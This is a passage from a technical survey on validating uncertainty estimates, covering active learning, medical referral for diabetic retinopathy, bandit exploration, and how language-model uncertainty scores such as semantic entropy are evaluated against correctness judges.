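Expected error reduction can differ greatly from regret. Suppose a network has a regret of 2 bits on a strange photograph unlike the rest of the test distribution, and only 0.2 bits on ordinary photographs of deer, which make up 10% of the test images. If one more deer label would reduce the regret on all deer by 0.02 bits, the average test loss would fall by 0.002 bits. A label for the strange photograph might remove all 2 bits there, but if such photographs make up 0.01% of test images, the average loss would fall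 by only 0.0002 bits. A deer label is the better choice, although the network's regret on deer is a tenth as large.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the true regret is a good rule for choosing which images to label. They used DCIC, a collection of image datasets with several labels per image, and APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with many people's guesses of each person's age. Because they had annotators' votes for the images in the pool, they could compute the current network's regret on each image and label those where it was highest. The table shows the change in average accuracy on DCIC and average test error on APPA-REAL, compared with choosing images at random. Positive numbers mean that choosing by true regret did better.

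| Dataset | Training on annotators' votes | Training on one label per image |
|---|---|---|
| DCIC, median of five datasets | −0.2% | −4.0% |
| APPA-REAL | +2.8% | +7.5% |

On DCIC, choosing labels by the true regret was no better than choosing at random with annotators' votes and worse with single labels, where the results ranged from −7.4% to +0.5%. It helped on APPA-REAL, but on both collections standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, generally led to better choices. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as regret, a perfect estimate can therefore fail a downstream test, though someone who defines it as the information a label provides would say that regret was the wrong estimate.

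An inaccurate estimate can also pass such a test. In the experiments that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines, predictive entropy tended to estimate how far a model's uncertainty would eventually fall more accurately than BALD did, but BALD chose better points to label. The paper suggests that BALD is more accurate about how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty over the parameters, which matters more when each round adds only a few labels. It also notes that scores aimed at predictions rather than parameters can do even better.

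The choice of loss used to define the score has a less consistent effect. The zero-one score, which did best for active learning in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, directs labels to images whose predicted class is in dispute. In Paplhám and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it had only a small advantage over the log-loss score. It did better for seven of thirteen methods, worse for two and the same for four, and the difference was always under two percentage points.

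### Referring patients to a doctor

Medical referral is selective prediction in which some errors do more harm than others. Toure and Stephens (*Not Just How Much, But Where*, 2026) studied diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections and sorted them into four grades of severity, the upper two of which need treatment. Their Bayesian network graded each photograph 30 times, each time with weights sampled from an approximate posterior.

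The system refers the patients with the highest uncertainty scores and grades the rest itself. Toure and Stephens measured the share of patients needing treatment whom the system did not refer and wrongly graded as safe. They computed the area under the curve of this share against coverage, the fraction of patients the system grades itself. At 80% coverage, the system missed 40% of the patients needing treatment when it used predictive entropy as the referral score, and 34% when it used mutual information.

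Their own score divides mutual information among the classes. The share of class k is approximately

C_k = variance of p_k / (2 × mean of p_k),

where p_k is the class's probability across the 30 samples. Suppose the samples put a severe grade at 2% half the time and 10% the other half, so the mean is 6%. For another patient, they put it at 46% or 54%, so the mean is 50%. The variance is the same for both, but C_k is about eight times as large for the first patient. The score therefore still detects disagreement about a dangerous grade that the network thinks unlikely. Referring patients by the largest C_k among the severe grades reduced the missed share at 80% coverage to 30%.

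The next table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better, for two ways of approximating the posterior. The last score is high only when the samples differ in how they divide probability between a safe grade and a severe one.

| Referral score | Variational inference | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| Largest C_k among severe grades | 0.285 | 0.419 |
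| Safe–severe trade-off | 0.416 | 0.197 |

The best score under variational inference barely beat mutual information under dropout, and the last score's advantage grew from small to very large. The safe–severe score also had an advantage under a deep ensemble, so a hospital couldn't choose a referral score without knowing how its network approximates the posterior.

The scores that helped most with referral were not the best for detection. In a separate test, Toure and Stephens trained a network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and used newborns as the OOD data. The sum of C_k over both outcomes detected the newborns with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.740 for C_k for death alone. A detector has to respond to any unfamiliar patient, while a referral system should focus on the mistakes that do the most harm.

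It is less clear that referral needs epistemic uncertainty at all. The ten scores in the retinopathy comparison did not include the averaged probability that a patient has a severe grade. For a patient the network calls safe, that probability is the model's estimate of the chance of a missed case, so it is the natural candidate for the best score. The test photographs also came from the same pooled collections as the training photographs, so the experiment doesn't show which score would work best at a hospital with a different camera.

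### Exploring unfamiliar options

Epistemic uncertainty matters more directly in exploration. In a simple bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and a new option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The system learns about the new option only by trying it, and is scored on its total number of successes.

One simple rule always picks the option with the higher expected success rate, and picks the new one in a tie. It uses the new option until failures outnumber successes. If the new option succeeds 90% of the time, there is a 1/9 chance (about 11%) that this eventually happens, after which the system uses the worse option forever.

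Thompson sampling draws a success rate for the new option at random from the posterior and uses the option if that rate is above 50%. After a single failure, the expected rate is one third, but the posterior still gives a 25% chance that the true rate is above 50%, so the system tries the option again a quarter of the time. After ten failures and no successes, that chance is about 0.05%, so the system almost never tries the option.

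Here the size of the uncertainty matters as well as the ranking. If an approximate posterior is much too narrow, nearly every draw after the first failure is close to one third, and the system gives up almost as quickly as the simple rule. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would not reveal this error.

The value of exploring also depends on how many choices remain. With one choice left, both options have a 50% chance of success, so the choice doesn't matter. With two left, the system should try the new option first. If it succeeds, its expected success rate rises to two thirds and the system uses it again. If it fails, the system returns to the familiar option. This plan gives 1.083 expected successes, compared with 1 for using the familiar option twice. The system is equally uncertain about the new option in both situations, but exploring it is useful only when the system can still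 act on what it learns. The best score for exploration therefore combines an option's expected reward with the value of the information it would provide.

### Testing the estimate or the whole system

A decision test measures everything that affects the decision, including the network's accuracy, the threshold and the penalties for errors, so it is hard to tell from the result whether the uncertainty estimate itself is good. In Paplhám and colleagues' active learning experiment on CIFAR-10, each network started with 1,000 labels and received 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The table gives the average test accuracy when images were selected using the epistemic or the aleatoric estimate.

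| Method | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.733 |
| Bayesian network (variational inference) | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The choice of uncertainty estimate changed the results by about one point or less for three of the four methods, even though aleatoric uncertainty should be a poor guide to which examples to label. The methods themselves differed by up to 21 points, and most of that difference must come from how well each one learns from a small training set. DDU's density had worked well for choosing which handwritten digits to label, but here it did worse than DDU's aleatoric estimate.

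A comparison of 31 labelling runs that all retrained the same kind of network gave a similar result. Average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how small the networks' regret was under log loss, but only 0.17 with how well the epistemic estimate ranked that regret.

Rescaling the metric partly separates the quality of the uncertainty estimate from the quality of the network's predictions, but it may reverse the conclusion. On CIFAR-10H, evidential deep learning was the best of fourteen methods at ordering images by regret, with a rescaled area of 0.153 compared with 0.478 for the deep ensemble (lower is better). But its unscaled area, which also reflects the size of the network's regret, was the worst, at 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the ensemble. A user who needs low regret on the answered images would do better with the ensemble, even though its estimate ordered images by regret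 less well.

People who favour decision tests can argue that only the user's choice between complete systems matters, because an uncertainty estimate that ranks a network's errors perfectly is of little use if that network makes many more errors than the alternatives. This is right for a hospital making that choice, and the hospital should measure missed cases using its own costs, referral capacity and patients.

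It is less convincing for researchers developing uncertainty methods, who want to know whether an improvement will carry over to a better network or a different decision. They can keep the predictions fixed and change only the score, as Toure and Stephens did. The results still depend on the posterior approximation, but the network's accuracy can't explain the differences between scores.

By the theorem about abstaining, accurate separate estimates of the aleatoric term and the regret would suit every combination of limits on risk and regret, including those nobody has chosen yet. No single decision test measures this benefit. The benefit does not extend to every use, since choosing labels by the true regret worked poorly on DCIC, and the best score for detection is a density ratio. A high AUROC against SVHN is therefore evidence about one decision, whether to raise an alarm when an image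 resembles a house number more than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

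## Validating uncertainty estimates for language models

Researchers test most uncertainty estimates for language models with selective prediction. They ask a model questions, compute an uncertainty score for each answer, and measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC in this test is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right answer.

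Researchers rarely use OOD detection to validate uncertainty estimates for language models because it is hard to say which prompts are out-of-distribution. Someone who trains a CIFAR-10 classifier knows that the training set contains no house numbers. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that developers often do not disclose a language model's training text, and that the training sets are so vast that they seem to cover everything. Vashurin and colleagues therefore used image classifiers to test the epistemic part of a method they had developed mainly for language models.

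### Semantic entropy

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the entropy of its text can be high even when the model is certain of the answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove the effect of wording, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a version of it in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. A separate network judges whether one answer implies another. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "a city in Australia" would be in different groups.

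Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six of the answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers have different wordings, a method that compares only the text would count ten different answers and get 3.32 bits.

The example counts samples, but other versions weight each group by the probabilities the model gives to the answers in it. Both methods only estimate semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that the true value is unknown for any real model, and compares estimates from ten samples with estimates from a hundred. An estimate from ten samples can be at most 3.32 bits, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers and the true value is 6.64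 bits.

Kuhn and colleagues reported that semantic entropy predicted errors better than ordinary entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on three question-answering datasets, using another language model to mark the answers, and reports an average AUROC of 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.712 for Mistral-7B. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the AUROC for Falcon-7B ranged from 0.665 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.831 on biomedical questions.

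Other 2026 comparisons found results near chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59 on four tasks for Llama-2-13B-Chat. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.699 on one dataset and 0.459 on another, where almost all the model's answers seem to have been wrong. The named models are all small, and some date from 2023, so these figures may not hold for the largest current models.

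### What the test measures

The next table shows why semantic entropy can fail to predict errors. It gives ten sampled answers in three invented cases.

| Question | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 1.30 | Mostly right |
| Capital of Australia, asked of a worse model | 10 Sydney | 0 | Wrong |
| Name a planet with rings | 3 Saturn, 3 Jupiter, 2 Uranus, 2 Neptune | 1.97 | All right |

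The model that always gives the wrong answer, Sydney, gets the lowest possible uncertainty score, and the question with four right answers gets the highest. Both would count as failures in a test of whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, but it distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.58. The paper attributes this to models learning the misconceptions and repeating them confidently. Classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations got AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92, but training them requires examples already marked right or wrong.

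A model that always says Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia has a large regret. But if most of the training text contained the same mistake, other models trained on it would also say Sydney, so a correct estimate of their disagreement would be low. Checking answers against the truth therefore tests an estimate of regret better than an estimate of disagreement.

Semantic entropy also comes from a single model, so all of it is aleatoric under the standard entropy formula. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most work on detecting these errors considers a given model's aleatoric uncertainty, although the errors arise because the model lacks knowledge.

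Scores meant to measure epistemic uncertainty can be poor predictors of whether an answer is correct. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), an epistemic score predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55 on two question sets, averaged over four models. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, got 0.69 on TriviaQA. The paper suggests that a model recalling facts may be equally confident when right and when wrong, so that uncertainty and correctness are nearly independent. But the score may instead be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations.

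### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that researchers usually test uncertainty methods on questions with unambiguous answers, and that the methods perform worse when there is aleatoric uncertainty. They give a theoretical explanation for the drop in performance and introduce two datasets of ambiguous questions.

The three cases in the table show why ambiguity matters. If a question has only one right answer, any entropy above zero means the model gives some probability to wrong answers. In the first case, the model gives Canberra 60%, so its regret under log loss is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. High entropy is therefore a reliable sign of regret, but low entropy doesn't rule it out. If a question has several right answers, high entropy is not a reliable sign of regret. For example, when the model's probabilities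 for the four ringed planets match the true ones, its entropy is 1.97 bits and its regret is zero.

Ambiguous questions are common in practice. Vashurin and colleagues took 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real search queries, and 1,141 of them had more than one interpretation.

Measuring regret on such questions requires a true probability for each answer. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes how Tomov and colleagues' MAQA* dataset gets these probabilities. A program extracts keywords from the question, counts how often each valid answer appears with them in three large text collections, and converts the counts into probabilities. Like the annotators' votes for CIFAR-10H, the resulting target does not depend on the model.

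But how often people write about an answer doesn't measure how correct it is. Suppose Saturn gets 70% of the counts and the other three ringed planets get 10% each. A model that names all four equally often has a regret of 0.64 bits against this target, although all its answers are correct. The target suits a model trained to imitate text better than one trained to answer questions correctly.

### Deciding which answers are right

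In image classification, a program can check a prediction by comparing it with the label. A language model's answer may be right even if it shares few words with the reference answer, so researchers need a correctness function, a procedure that marks each answer as right or wrong. Many papers have used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, then calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the fraction of each answer that the sequence makes up.

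Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". The answer contains the whole reference, but six of its seven words don't match, so its overlap score is 0.25, which falls below a common threshold of 0.3 and counts as wrong. But if the reference is "the Battle of Hastings", the incorrect answer "the Battle of Bosworth" scores 0.75 and passes.

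Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as ways to mark answers right or wrong. Three people checked 200 answers and agreed with 40% of the "wrong" marks from ROUGE-L and 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. The table gives the AUROC of three uncertainty scores for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Perplexity is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words it writes, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across sampled answers.

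| Score | Answers marked by ROUGE-L | Answers marked by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first, although the answers and scores did not change. Perplexity's result falls 31% from its original 0.852. Janiak and colleagues report the fall as 45.9% because they calculate it as a percentage of the lower figure.

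Answer length explains part of the discrepancy. If a model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and an eight-token answer has a probability of 0.43. A score based on this probability rates long answers as more uncertain, and ROUGE-L often marks long answers wrong. Because both respond to length, the uncertainty score seems to detect errors.

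*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) tested how much the choice of correctness function affects evaluations of uncertainty methods. The study combined eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions on four datasets and four models, and collected four human judgments for each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the human judgments. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when word overlap determined correctness, but it ranked last when a language model was the judge.

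Janiak and colleagues found that length was still useful when a language model was the judge. For Mistral-7B, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, against 0.732 for semantic entropy. Their result may differ from that of Santilli and colleagues because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. It may also differ because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and refusals may be longer than the short answers these questions need.

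A judge that makes random mistakes does less damage. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a judge flips each mark with probability p, the expected AUROC becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66, so the methods' ranking stays the same. Labeling mistakes that depend on the answer can change the ranking. Santilli and colleagues prove that a method's AUROC is too high if its confident answers are more likely to be wrongly marked as right.

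Such errors can arise even without an effect of length. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that grades answers using a network that judges whether one sentence implies another. Semantic entropy uses the same type of network to group answers. If one network did both jobs and failed to recognise certain paraphrases, it would split right answers into too many groups and also mark them wrong. The entropy would then appear to predict errors that were actually the network's grading mistakes.

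Researchers can also choose the correctness function that makes their method look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each method ranked in the top three across question-answering tests, first with marks averaged over several judges and then with the function that favoured the method most. The top-three rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% for semantic entropy, from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, and from 31.2% to 56.2% for answer length.

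Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judges, because the standard deviation of an AUROC measured with a single judge can reach 0.04, about as large as many of the gaps between methods. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation. They also suggest tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests. Simple methods were competitive on many of these tasks, and no method was best on all of them.

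These repairs make the marks more accurate, but the test still measures how well a score predicts errors from all sources. It therefore validates the score as a measure of total uncertainty, and as a measure of epistemic uncertainty only on questions where the researcher knows that aleatoric uncertainty is near zero.

### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024 to isolate epistemic uncertainty by removing ambiguity from the question. They generate several clarified versions of it and compare the answers. They treat variation in the answers between versions as aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy within a version as epistemic.

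Suppose someone asks "Who won the race?" and could equally well mean either of two races with different winners. If a model can correctly name both winners, its answers have 1 bit of entropy before clarification and none afterwards, so the method correctly estimates zero epistemic uncertainty. But if someone asks for the result of a fair coin toss, clarification doesn't reduce the 1 bit of entropy. Vashurin and colleagues object that the method would count this bit as epistemic, although no better model could remove it.

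They instead split a prediction's expected loss into three terms. Specification uncertainty is the expected reduction in loss from learning what the user meant. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that remains for a perfect predictor who knows what the user meant. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's regret. For the race, specification uncertainty is 1 bit and the other terms are zero. For the coin toss, residual aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit.

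Vashurin and colleagues estimated the epistemic term with five copies of a Gemma model, fine-tuned on the same questions in different orders, and also with a group of four different pretrained models. Another language model wrote five clarifications for each question. The specification term was the best of the three at detecting ambiguous questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.67 on AmbigQA. The table shows how well each term predicted errors on the 830 AmbigQA questions with a single interpretation.

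| | Gemma E2B copies | Gemma E4B copies | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22.5% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| AUROC, residual aleatoric term | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| AUROC, epistemic term | 0.683 | 0.680 | 0.543 |
| AUROC, specification term | 0.528 | 0.554 | 0.723 |

Vashurin and colleagues expect the residual aleatoric term to predict errors on familiar data, so they take its results as support for their decomposition. But factual questions with a single interpretation usually have a single right answer, so their true aleatoric uncertainty should be small. The models got at least 63% of these questions wrong, mostly because they did not know the answers, so an accurate decomposition should attribute most of the uncertainty to the epistemic term.

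A likely explanation is that the copies spread their answers in similar ways, like the two cat–dog models that both gave 50% to the same animal. Fine-tuning copies of one model in different orders does little to change what they learned in pretraining.

Vashurin and colleagues ran the image experiment to show that the epistemic term works where out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are available. They trained 20 classifiers on ImageNet and used ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes as the OOD data. As the equivalent of clarifying a question, they covered part of each image with a grey mask and used an image generator to fill the gap in five ways. In the ImageNet photographs, the size of the mask relative to the main object varied.

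| Mask size | Epistemic term | Residual aleatoric term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| 100% | 0.640 | 0.459 | 0.487 |

The epistemic term had a clear advantage only when the mask covered the whole object. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that the masked ImageNet photographs can count as out-of-distribution. ImageNet-R also involves covariate shift, so a network may be right to be confident about its images. The test is only indirect evidence about language models.

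### Repeating an answer in the prompt

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues put one of the model's earlier answers back into the prompt and check whether it changes the next answer. Repeating an answer should have little effect on the probabilities of the others if the model has learned the subject well, but if it hasn't, it is more likely to give the repeated answer.

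Suppose a model guesses Leeds or York with equal probability when asked for the birthplace of an obscure poet, and always copies whichever answer the prompt repeats. The mutual information between the repeated answer and the next one is 1 bit. When asked to name a planet with rings, the model may keep naming all four as often as before, whichever one the prompt repeats, so the mutual information is zero. Semantic entropy would rank the planet question as more uncertain, at 1.97 bits against 1 bit for the poet. Mutual information can therefore separate a question with several right answers from one that the model can't answer.

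This method can't detect a firm misconception, because a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital won't change its answer. A model that tends to copy text from its prompt would also appear ignorant of things it knows. Ielanskyi and colleagues list this work among the papers that evaluate on question answering and judge correctness by word overlap, so the evidence for the method is open to the same objections as the evidence for other methods.

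### Questions the model cannot answer from its training

A more direct test uses questions whose answers the researcher knows the model doesn't have. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that the textual equivalent of a foreign image would be a question about something that hasn't happened yet or is otherwise unknown. They tested questions whose answers are controversial or unknown, and questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They also shuffled the words of passages to see whether uncertainty rose. Dividing some scores by answer length helped on the shuffled passages but hurt performance in almost all their other tests, so here too the ranking of methods depends on the test.

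Unanswerable questions are an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty estimates. If a passage leaves a question open, the correct response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a good model should give that response with confidence. More training could not supply the missing fact, so uncertainty about it is not epistemic in the usual sense.

Questions about invented people raise a similar problem. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models tend to give coherent but false answers when asked about a possibly fictional person. If a model makes up a different biography each time, its semantic entropy is high. If it replies "I know of no such person" ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, although this is the better response. If every invented name were labelled as a case that should have high uncertainty, the better model would get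 a lower AUROC. A researcher would have to count the "no such person" replies separately, and check that the invented name doesn't belong to a real person.

Questions about events after training come closest to a fair test of ignorance, because the model cannot have learned the answers. However, the familiar questions used for comparison must be chosen carefully. If they ask who won a race in 2015 and the unfamiliar ones ask who won it last month, a score that only responds to recent dates would get an AUROC of 1. The smooth backgrounds in SVHN create the same problem in image benchmarks.

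Asking two versions of a model the same question, one trained before the event and one after it, would avoid this problem, because a fall in the later version's uncertainty score could not come from the question's wording or date. The two versions should otherwise be as similar as possible. For example, the later one could be made by training the earlier one further on a small amount of new text that reports the result. Comparison questions about events that the new text doesn't mention would show whether the extra training had lowered the score in general. This test requires access to the training process, which researchers have for small open models but usually not for the largest commercial ones.
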